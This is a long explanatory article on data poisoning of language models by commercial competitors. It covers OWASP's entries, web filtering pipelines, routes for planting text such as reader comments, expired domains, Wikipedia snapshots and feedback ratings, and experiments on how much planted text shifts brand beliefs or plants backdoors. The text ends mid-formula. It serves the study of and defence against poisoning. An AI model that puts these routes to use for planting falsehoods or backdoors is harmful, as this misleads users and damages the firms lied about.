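# Falsified documents planted by competitors in the training data of commercial language models

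## What is the attack, and who is attacking whom?

A large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns most of what it can say about the world from published text, much of it on the open web. Developers collect far more of this text than anybody could read, so a company could try to sabotage a rival by publishing false documents about it, in the hope that a model will learn from them and repeat the falsehood to its users. Security researchers treat this tactic as a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately altering or adding to the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. A planted document is the false text itself, whether the model learns from it in training or reads it later.

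In an invented example, Arden and Brill both make office printers. Arden publishes web pages with fabricated test results showing that three in ten of Brill's B40 printers break down within a year. Some months later, an AI developer collects new web text that includes Arden's pages and trains a model on it. An office manager asks a chatbot built on that model which printer to buy, and the chatbot advises against the B40 because of its poor reliability record, without giving a source. Brill loses the sale and never learns of the conversation.

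Arden needs only a website for this attack. Nobody breaks into a computer, so the alarms that a security team normally watches would not go off. By contrast, *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, describes the poisoning of a company's internal data as the last step in an ordinary intrusion, which begins with stolen credentials, an account with too many permissions, or an insider.

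### How a model is made, and where false text can get in

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a commercial model. The model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token (the unit of text a model works with, about three quarters of an English word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model has a statistical picture of what people write about nearly everything. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a page of made-up test results trains the model in the same way as a page of real ones.

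It matters where a model's training text comes from. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of security risks. Its early draft on language models (OWASP, 2023) lists some of the usual sources: Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train models such as GPT-3; two collections called WebText and OpenWebText; and books, which made up 16% of GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 is old now, but pretraining still draws mostly on the web.

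A freshly pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. One part of this is fine-tuning, which OWASP's *LLM03* describes as training the existing model further on a curated set of inputs and the outputs it should give. Developers also use pairs of answers with one marked as better, so that the model learns which kind to prefer. An outsider like Arden would find it harder to tamper with these stages, because the developer or its contractors choose most of the examples. But some systems learn from what their users type, and OWASP warned that false material entered in a prompt to such a system could end up in the model.

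Retrieval happens after training. When a user asks a question, the system looks up documents, often by web search, and adds them to the text the model processes before it answers. These documents do not change the model itself. If Brill gets Arden's pages taken down, a system that relied on retrieval stops finding them. A falsehood learned in training, however, stays in the model for every user until the developer retrains or replaces it. The same planted document can turn up in a search this month and in a training set next year. The office manager could not tell from the chatbot's answer alone whether the falsehood came from retrieval or training.

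OWASP also lists embedding, the conversion of text into lists of numbers, as a point of entry. Retrieval systems often use these numbers to find passages with similar meanings, so a document planted this way usually behaves like any other retrieved page. Vectra AI adds the tools and stored memory of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. These entry points matter more to an intruder than to a competitor such as a printer maker.

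### The OWASP entries

Much of the attention to poisoning by competitors goes back to a few sentences in OWASP's lists. O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, by Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, describes how that list began. In the spring of 2023 he collected research papers, summarised them with ChatGPT, and had ChatGPT draft a top ten in the format of OWASP's existing list for web applications. He sent the draft to one of OWASP's founders. A working group formed, and after about a month it had more than 370 members and a public draft, version 0.5.

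The draft's entry on training data poisoning, dated July 1, 2023, describes "a malicious actor, or a competitor brand" who deliberately creates inaccurate or malicious documents aimed at a model's training data. The "victim model" then trains on the falsified information and passes it on to its consumers. The entry uses the same wording twice, once as an example of the vulnerability and once as an attack scenario.

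Later editions shortened this description. In the slides for version 1.0, OWASP (2023) described the attacker only as a "malicious actor or competitor", although a copy of the full entry, *LLM03*, still has the "competitor brand" among its examples. In version 1.1, released that October, OWASP (2023) widened the target from training data in general to pretraining data, fine-tuning data and embeddings, and pointed readers to two known ways of tampering with web datasets. OWASP (2024) dates the next edition, titled 2025, to November 18, 2024. Its entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, mentions the competitor in only one sentence, in which "a malicious actor or competitor creates falsified documents for training" and the model's outputs reflect the inaccuracies. The word "brand" is gone, and the entry's list of common vulnerabilities mentions only malicious actors and attackers. These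 cuts seem to have been made for length rather than because OWASP changed its mind.

The 2023 and 2025 entries describe a risk but document no case of it. The group behind version 1.1 spent a month brainstorming, wrote up 43 possible threats and voted to narrow them to ten. The 2025 entry lists eleven references, including ones on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, and PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which the firm Mithril Security hid an altered model on a public repository to spread fake news. None of the titles concerns a company that poisoned data to hurt a rival. The competitor scenario is therefore something a large group of informed people thought could happen, which is a reason to look into it but not evidence that anyone has done it.

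OWASP (2026) published a newer edition in early August 2026, in which data poisoning drops from fourth to fifth, as LLM05:2026. Judging by its opening sentence, which Vectra AI quotes, the new entry covers accidents caused by an unsafe process as well as deliberate attacks, and tampering with the model's own files as well as with its data. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security-training company HackerDNA, developers cannot patch a poisoned model as they would a software bug, and have to recheck the data, retrain, or replace the model.

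The bigger change is in the ranking method. In OWASP's announcement of the edition (2026), Wilson said the project had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the group gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave this record a quarter of the weight in the ranking and the members' vote the rest.

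Brill's trouble probably wouldn't show up in such a record. People report software flaws to vulnerability databases, and a chatbot's negative description of a printer doesn't look much like a software flaw. Anyone who did report it would naturally label it misinformation, a separate entry on the list, because from the outside a planted falsehood looks the same as an ordinary model error. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. Other surveys don't fill the gap either. Vectra AI searched several of the large annual reports on cybersecurity and AI for any figure on how often data poisoning occurs, and found none.

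Data poisoning does happen. Vectra AI cites at least four large-scale attempts between late 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam classifier. But the attackers were probably spammers who wanted their mail delivered, which is very different from one company lying about another.

### Whose competitor?

OWASP doesn't specify whose competitor it means. "Competitor brand" suggests a firm like Arden. But the only victim in the scenario is the model, and version 1.1 is written for developers, data scientists and security staff who build things with language models. In the 2023 entry's warning about harm to "brand reputation", the phrase most naturally means the reputation of whoever runs the model. The scenario has no counterpart to Brill, the company that Arden lied about.

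The attacker's identity matters because different attackers want different things. A seller of ordinary goods, such as Arden, wants customers. Any chatbot that repeats its story helps, and Arden would like all of them to do so. This is at least possible, since many developers collect the same public pages. Arden doesn't want to damage the model in other ways, because people are more likely to act on its bad advice about the B40 if they trust its other advice.

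An AI developer attacking another developer has nearly the opposite aim, because it wants the rival's model to perform badly and its users to leave. OWASP's 2023 entry mentions AutoPoison, research code that illustrates both motives. One of its attacks would suit a seller, since it makes a model promote a brand name, and another would suit a rival developer by making the model refuse to respond. Planting documents on the open web creates a problem for the developer that Arden doesn't have, because any AI company might collect them, including the developer itself. It could filter them out of its own data, since it knows which they are, but it would still poison the data of every other company that collected them, along with its target's. An AI developer could also act as a seller, just as Arden does, and publish false reports for every chatbot to pick up, for example that a rival's model leaks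 customer data.

Either of them might hire a marketing firm. Firms already sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing content designed to influence what AI systems say about a product or company. GEO need not involve lying. A hired firm has experience and puts some distance between the lie and whoever profits from it. Arden's managers might have asked only for better results in chatbot answers, without asking how the firm would get them. This makes it harder to say who the attacker is, because one party wrote the text, another paid for it, and the people who paid may not have known it was false.

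The developer and the company lied about are both victims, but their positions are very different. Brill bears the loss and has good reason to investigate, but it can examine only the chatbot's answers and whatever pages it can find on the web. The developer holds the training data, and with it most of the evidence, but one wrong opinion about one printer does it very little harm. Only when an AI developer is the target does the same company have both the motive and the means to investigate. The office manager, who may have bought the worse printer, is also a victim, though not an intended one.

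### Changing a belief or planting a trigger

Arden wants the model to give the same bad account of the B40 to anyone who asks. This is belief manipulation, a form of poisoning that changes what a model says on a subject for every user, with no trigger phrase. ("Belief" here means a tendency to produce one claim over another.) A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Otherwise the model behaves normally, which makes a backdoor hard to test for, as OWASP notes in the 2025 entry.

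Other writers make roughly the same distinction. Lakera, an AI security company, separates triggered poisoning from broad biasing, where skewed data nudges a model towards systematic errors. The academic survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) sorts poisoning attacks on machine learning in general into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Belief manipulation fits best under "targeted", since it distorts the model's answers on one subject and leaves most of the model alone. The fit is imperfect because the scheme was developed around systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters, and a chatbot's account of a printer can't be measured as precisely.

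A backdoor is mostly useless to a competitor like Arden because somebody has to enter the trigger, and office managers have no reason to type a secret string into a chatbot. If Arden chose an ordinary phrase as the trigger, such as the name "B40", everyone who asked about the printer by name would activate the backdoor, and the attack would effectively be belief manipulation. The harms in OWASP's backdoor scenario are bypassed logins, stolen data and hidden commands, which are an intruder's goals. The most likely exception is an AI developer trying to embarrass a rival, since it could type the trigger itself in front of an audience.

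Belief manipulation is also easier to detect than a backdoor, because Brill can find the falsehood by asking about its own printer. Brill would still have to work out whether the claim came from planted documents, an error by the model or a real fault in the B40.

This affects how far the published experiments apply. The trigger in a backdoor experiment can be a string that rarely appears elsewhere in the training data, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. But the B40's owners, reviewers and manufacturer all write about it, and Arden's claims have to compete with theirs. That probably takes more false text, at least for a well-known product. In a much-quoted 2025 experiment, which Vectra AI summarises, researchers planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and they called it narrow themselves. An experiment published in Nature Medicine the same year is closer to Arden's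 purpose. Researchers replaced a small share of a model's training text with medical misinformation and measured how often the model then produced harmful medical statements.

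## How can a planted document get into the training data?

In both of those experiments, the researchers put the false text directly into the training data. Arden can only publish its pages on the web, and most web pages never reach a finished training set. Before pretraining starts, a series of programs collects pages, reduces them to plain text and throws most of them away.

### From web page to training text

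Leading AI companies rarely describe these programs in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, gives the number of documents left after nearly every step. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in the models' pretraining data.

The first step is crawling, in which a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page it visits. For their web text, Olmo 3's developers took 104 crawls from Common Crawl, the public archive, which came to 252.6 billion documents. Many pages are never saved, because site owners can turn crawlers away and a crawler may never find a new site that nobody links to. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that many sites use to load their text, so some pages are archived without their content.

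Text extraction comes next. A saved page contains code and menus as well as its main text, and an extractor tries to keep only the main text. The choice of extractor has a large effect on which pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three widely used extractors on the same crawled pages and then applied the same filters each time. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. One developer could therefore keep Arden's page while another lost it, only because they used different extractors. Some developers also discard reader comments at this point. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, leaves them out and includes only pages with more than 300 characters of text. That limit and failed extractions together removed 58% of the initial material.

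Olmo 3's developers then applied many simple rules. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or stock spam phrases. They also used a small language classifier to remove pages that weren't in English. Together these filters removed about 85% of the documents.

Deduplication removed most of the rest. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, partly because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly. A second pass removed near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites with different headers, and a third pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection. If Arden put an identical page on a hundred websites, the developers would end up with one copy.

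Finally, the developers scored each page for quality, using a classifier they had trained to prefer text that resembles helpful explanations and chatbot conversations over ordinary web pages. Within each of 24 topics, they favoured the pages that scored well and repeated the best of them up to seven times. A false page written in the preferred style could therefore count for more in training than an accurate page with a lower score.

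| Olmo 3's web text | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Saved by Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After the rules and the English filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

The last figure is about 1.2% of the first, but Arden's odds would be somewhat better than that, because a page that Common Crawl saved ten times without changes counts as ten documents in the first row and at most one in the last.

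Some web text is also used again after pretraining. Olmo 3's developers trained the models on a further 100 billion tokens, of which 22% came from high-quality web pages and 6% from a synthetic set of questions and answers based on Reddit.

### What the filters miss

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using text that people had published to spoil or hinder AI training. One source was Poison Fountain, an online service that generates fluent technical prose and computer code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them.

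The researchers then rebuilt four public filtering pipelines and ran Poison Fountain's material through them. The pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of ordinary code from the public site GitHub. Of the three pipelines for prose, each named after the public dataset it produced, C4 kept 50.8% of the prose, FineWeb 13.0% and DCLM 0.1%. Most of the rejected prose failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. The same rule removed genuine technical manuals even more often, so it caught the false text because that text looked like a manual.

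A document that passes a rebuilt filter may still not get into a real dataset, so the researchers also searched the archives for this kind of material. They checked eight web addresses that members of online communities had disclosed. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved a total of 564 different machine-generated junk documents from three of these addresses. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one used scripts to load its text, and one didn't appear in the archive.

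One of the three successful addresses was a maze built with Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless series of computer-generated pages. It was the only one old enough to have reached FineWeb, which covered crawls up to June 2025. The researchers searched the FineWeb text from two crawls that had saved a total of 36 pages from the maze, and found one of those pages. Its timestamp matched that of the Common Crawl copy to the second. One in 36 is close to the 3% that their rebuilt FineWeb pipeline let through.

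That page is gibberish about the Red Sox and Las Vegas, and the maze was built to waste crawlers' time, not to spread false claims about a company. It still got from a website into a dataset that developers use for pretraining.

### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

An attacker who knows in advance which pages a dataset will contain doesn't have to hope that a crawler finds their own. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to exploit this.

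One method exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs the addresses of about 400 million images with captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. Some of those sites have since closed, and anyone can register an expired address and put a different image there. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in a similar dataset, COYO-700M, for $60 a year. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought some of the expired addresses, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate simulation on their own computers, swapping 1,000 images was enough to make a model misidentify a chosen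 picture 60% of the time.

The second route is through Wikipedia. Developers usually download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, which its operators publish twice a month, instead of crawling the site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot. The program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when to make the edit. Carlini and colleagues used the accuracy of such estimates and records of how quickly editors had undone past edits to calculate that an attacker could get false text into about 6.5% of English articles. The figure was higher for most of the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep any real attack well below these rates.

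Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the first route. In the two image datasets they checked, the closest match was an address that a reseller had bought and filled with advertisements. After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish digital fingerprints of their images, which let downloaders detect a swapped image. The researchers also told Wikipedia's operators about the second route and suggested copying articles into each snapshot in random order, or delaying the snapshot's release until editors had time to correct it.

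Neither route would help Arden much. The first changes pictures but not captions, and it doesn't work on saved copies of pages, such as Common Crawl's. The second depends on Wikipedia, which has few articles about individual office printers. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied only 0.067% of the documents Olmo 3's developers collected, and the copy they used dated from March 2023, 21 months before their newest web pages. But the rest of the web is harder to protect. As Carlini and colleagues point out, Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who reviews changes, and honest pages can change completely between crawls.

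### Comments on other people's websites

Later work turned to the open web itself, and to text that an attacker can add to sites it doesn't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, worked out how often a planted reader comment would end up in training data. Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, meaning the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies three numbers:

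inclusion probability = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to pages that got through the step before.

For the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they simulated the posting to avoid spamming real websites. In their saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the extractor that Olmo 3's developers had used, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

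For the third, they put the resulting pages through Olmo 3's filters. The simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English filter 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication made no difference. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would need about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the 2025 experiment. Arden doesn't want a backdoor, so it might need a very different number of documents.

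Each of the 190,000 "attempts" is a page picked at random from the crawl. About 97 in every 100 of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post fewer than 6,500 comments. However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If only those pages count, and they survive the later steps at the same rate, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. The attacker would then have to go through more than 800,000 pages to find enough places to post.

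The researchers also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. Somebody would reach that share only by trying to comment on every page in the archive. Most of the text on a poisoned page would still be somebody else's, and 250 comments of this length total about 12,500 tokens, out of nearly 6 trillion in Olmo 3's training data.

Whether a planted comment survives filtering seems to depend more on the page it sits on than on what it says. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only a little more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the survival rate didn't rise significantly.

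All of this comes from simulation, though the researchers confirmed on a private copy of WordPress, the popular website software, that an anonymous comment appeared in both the page and the extracted text. Live sites have moderators and spam defences that aren't visible in a saved page, so the true share of pages open to an attacker is probably below 3.4%. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already saved, so it leaves out the chance that no crawler returns after the comment is posted. It uses only one developer's filters, and another developer's figure could be many times higher or lower, since C4 kept half of Poison Fountain's prose and DCLM kept almost none. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted comments, and the models came to favour the brands that the comments praised.

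HALFLIFE doesn't cover Arden's original plan, which was to publish on its own website. Arden wouldn't need anyone's permission to do that, and an extractor would be more likely to keep the false text because it would be the main text of the page. Getting a crawler to visit the site might be the hard part.

### Why advertisements didn't work

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to online advertisements, which an advertiser can place on thousands of sites through an automated exchange without each owner's approval. This method failed because the page contains only an empty slot for the advertisement. A script fills the slot when somebody opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

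Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers collected 10,000 of the pages again with one that did. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% held a frame, which is a separate web page displayed inside the first. Browsers keep a frame's contents apart from the surrounding text. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was all automatic topic links from Google or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

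The analysis left out sponsored articles, which wouldn't run into this problem because they are part of a site's own text. But a publisher has to accept each one, so they are hard to place in large numbers.

### What commercial developers collect

Graf and colleagues warn that the crawlers of the big AI laboratories may differ from Common Crawl in what they visit, how often, and what they discard. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on those laboratories' data, but they now know slightly more about it because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, has been collecting these summaries, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes how much manual searching it took to find some of them.

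OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) both describe training data. Anthropic's summary describes its sources only in broad terms, as including "most forms of publicly available online data", which its crawlers gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic adds that its crawler skips password-protected pages and respects site owners' requests not to be crawled. Neither rule would exclude a public page of made-up printer tests if the site's owner allowed crawling, but it is unknown whether the page would remain in the training data after later processing.

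### Teaching a chatbot through its feedback buttons

Arden's staff could also use the chatbot itself. Many chatbots let people mark an answer as good or bad, and some developers use these ratings in post-training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model a falsehood this way. The user could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't write the answers, so they first had to get the model to produce the falsehood. The researchers asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approved the answer when the false one came up.

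Researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 90% were ordinary ratings from a public dataset and 10% were poisoned. The poisoned examples promoted falsehoods, such as the existence of an invented animal called a "wag". Before this training, the model picked the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions about such inventions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the poisoned prompts had also included the question the attacker cared about. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Mixing 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a rate of 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not notice the poisoning.

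These results are less alarming for Brill than they look, because the model only had to pick one of two prewritten answers, whereas an office manager asks an open question. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animals and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even after runs with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. The falsehood appeared in 16% of its answers only after a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned.

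Insecure computer code was the exception, with the model writing code that contained the planted weakness in 60% of open-ended tasks after only the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned. If they are right, an invented failure rate for the B40 would be one of the harder things to teach.

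The researchers also tried DPO, another common training method. They describe its effect as comparable, but the figures they give, 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, look much weaker. The whole experiment also assumes that the developer trains on users' ratings without screening them, and the researchers could not test any safeguards commercial systems may have.

### Purchased and contracted data

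Developers also pay for training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI companies on openness, quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which includes non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, and data from users who had agreed to share it. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, in similarly general terms, as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as text that other models generated.

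A competitor could in principle exploit this in two ways. A dishonest supplier could sell poisoned examples, or a contractor could unknowingly copy a false claim from a planted page while writing a model answer. The second seems more plausible for Arden because it needs no accomplice. It would also put the falsehood into a set of examples that is much smaller and more influential than the pretraining data.

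The evidence for either is thin. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the data-labelling firm Surge AI drew up a list of websites for gig workers to use or avoid while they helped to fine-tune Claude. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. If the report is right, contractors rely on ordinary websites, and for a while anyone could have looked up which ones. The report does not show that anybody planted false text on them.

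## How much false text does it take to change a model?

If some of Arden's text reaches a training set, it will be a tiny part of several trillion tokens and may change nothing. Researchers measure the amount needed either as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that comes from planted text, or as a count of planted documents or tokens. It matters to Arden which measure is right, because developers keep enlarging their training sets. If a falsehood needs a certain rate to change a model, Arden has to publish more each time they do, but if it needs a certain count, Arden's task stays the same, and a bigger training set may even be easier to get into.

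*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment with a real product, the iPhone. The researchers added sentences criticizing the iPhone to about 50,000 Reddit comments and fine-tuned a small language model on them. They then had the model continue the words "Apple iPhone" 100 times and counted the negative results by hand. The model began to produce negative text only with at least 50 planted examples, or about 0.1% of the comments. When the planted examples never mentioned the iPhone, 150 of them made nearly 20% of the continuations negative. The researchers called "Apple iPhone" a trigger, but the attack was close to belief manipulation because the trigger was a product's ordinary name.

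Other tasks needed different amounts. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a program that labels sentences as positive or negative, 50 planted examples among more than 67,000 were enough to make it mislabel every test sentence containing a chosen phrase. Translation was the hardest to corrupt. The researchers thought this was because a sentence nearly determines its own translation. This was an early hint that the amount of false text needed depends on how strongly the rest of the data determines the right answer.

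### HP against Epson

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested the effect of planted text in pretraining by training models from scratch in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, and planted text made up 0.1% of those tokens in the poisoned models.

The researchers tested three backdoors and one case of belief manipulation. To test belief manipulation, they drew up 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and chose at random which product to promote. Another 50 pairs concerned facts, and for these they always promoted the wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair, each with one answer favouring each side. The researchers put 40 of each pair's questions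 into the training data as short conversations with the promoted answer and kept the other ten for testing.

The test didn't require the model to write anything. For each question, the researchers calculated how probable the model found the two prepared answers, and they counted a success when

P(answer favouring HP) > P(answer favouring Epson).

In post-training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the poisoned models still favoured the promoted products and errors more often than unpoisoned models did. The effect also appeared at least sometimes in the text they generated. For example, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

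Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation only at 0.1% of the training data, which was 100 million tokens in their experiment and would be 15 billion for a model trained on 15 trillion. They are often cited for a much lower figure, 0.001%, but that was for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. They considered 0.1% within an attacker's reach mainly because of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose design they copied. That argument is weaker now, since Wikipedia is a far smaller part of the data collected for Olmo 3.

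### Citroen against Renault

Graf and colleagues tested lower rates when they trained models on planted comments. They reused three of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, promoting Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers by hand for each pair, giving reasons such as safety or cost, and used 40 for training and 20 for testing.

Researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They compared each model with a control trained in the same way but without the false text. The controls scored close to 50%, so they had no strong preference between the brands.

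The planted text affected the base models, which had been pretrained but not yet post-trained. At 1.3 billion parameters, planting text in 0.001% of the training data raised the preference for the promoted brand by 11.2 percentage points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much planted text raised it by only 19.0 points.

Most of this effect disappeared in post-training, which here consisted of supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples. In the largest model, the 11.2 points shrank to 2.3, and the 19.0 points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the effect. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, falling from 18.6 points to 7.4, while the two largest models kept under 15%. Commercial models are much bigger than any of these, so the trend is discouraging for Arden. But the trend comes from very small models, and with 20 test questions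 per pair, a gap of two or three points could be noise.

Graf and colleagues also varied the format of the planted text. The first version looked like a chatbot transcript, with labels for the user and the assistant. The second had only "Q:" and "A:", and the third had no labels, so it looked more like an ordinary comment and would be harder to filter out. At a poison rate of 0.1%, all three formats moved the base models by 17 to 21 points. After post-training, the largest model kept 2.6 points of the effect with the transcript format and 2.2 with "Q:" and "A:", but none with the unlabeled format (−0.3 points).

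Part of that drop may come from how the researchers ran the test. They questioned each base model in the format of its planted text, but the post-trained models in a standard chat format. A post-trained model could therefore have kept the association without showing it in the chat format. That would matter to somebody studying the model, but less to Brill, whose customers use the chat format.

It is unclear why post-training removed so much here when Zhang and colleagues found that the preference also survived in larger models and after DPO. They used different post-training data, more planted text and different questions, any of which might explain the difference.

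Post-training may also change brand preferences without any poisoning. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compares the brands that models name with the ones they recommend. For running shoes, models usually name Nike but recommend Brooks. Parikh followed such choices through the training stages of three open models. Supervised fine-tuning mostly did not change them. DPO moved them by 11 to 24 points towards the brands that models generally recommend, although the DPO data hardly mentioned brands. Parikh suspects that the models acquired this preference from the AI models that judged which answers were better.

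The shifts Parikh found are about as large as those from Graf and colleagues' heaviest poisoning, though the two used different measures. Graf and colleagues didn't use DPO or anything like it. In a commercial model, Arden's planted preference would go through a training stage that changes brand preferences anyway, and it could come out weaker or stronger.

### The 250 documents

The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues planted the gibberish backdoor mentioned earlier.

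The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data, as they do from developers. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. To see whether a backdoor worked, the researchers measured how much the unpredictability of a model's text rose after the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 on their scale as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size.

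The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of clean text also made little difference. The researchers concluded that the backdoor's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. They got similar results with a second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, and with backdoors planted during fine-tuning, where they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

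The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to make a chatbot warn people off the B40, mainly because nothing in the training data contradicted the planted documents, whereas the B40 has real reviews and real owners. Souly and colleagues also raise the possibility that more complicated behaviour needs more data, and producing gibberish is very simple behaviour.

They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the stage at which most of the brand preference disappeared in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

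Further pretraining can have a similar effect. Souly and colleagues took models in which the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters). The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had spread the planted text through the earlier training. They had too few cases to say why. Arden's falsehood might fade faster than a backdoor, because some of the later text could contradict it directly.

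The length of the documents also matters. Graf and colleagues' planted comments are so short that 250 of them contain only about 3% as many tokens as the planted text in Souly and colleagues' experiment. It would take about 8,400 such comments to match that amount.

### Does the count or the rate matter for beliefs?

Souly and colleagues could separate the two because they trained models of the same size on different amounts of clean text. Graf and colleagues didn't do this for brand preferences, and they report their results by poison rate. But they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens is easy to work out:

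poison tokens = parameters × 40 × poison rate

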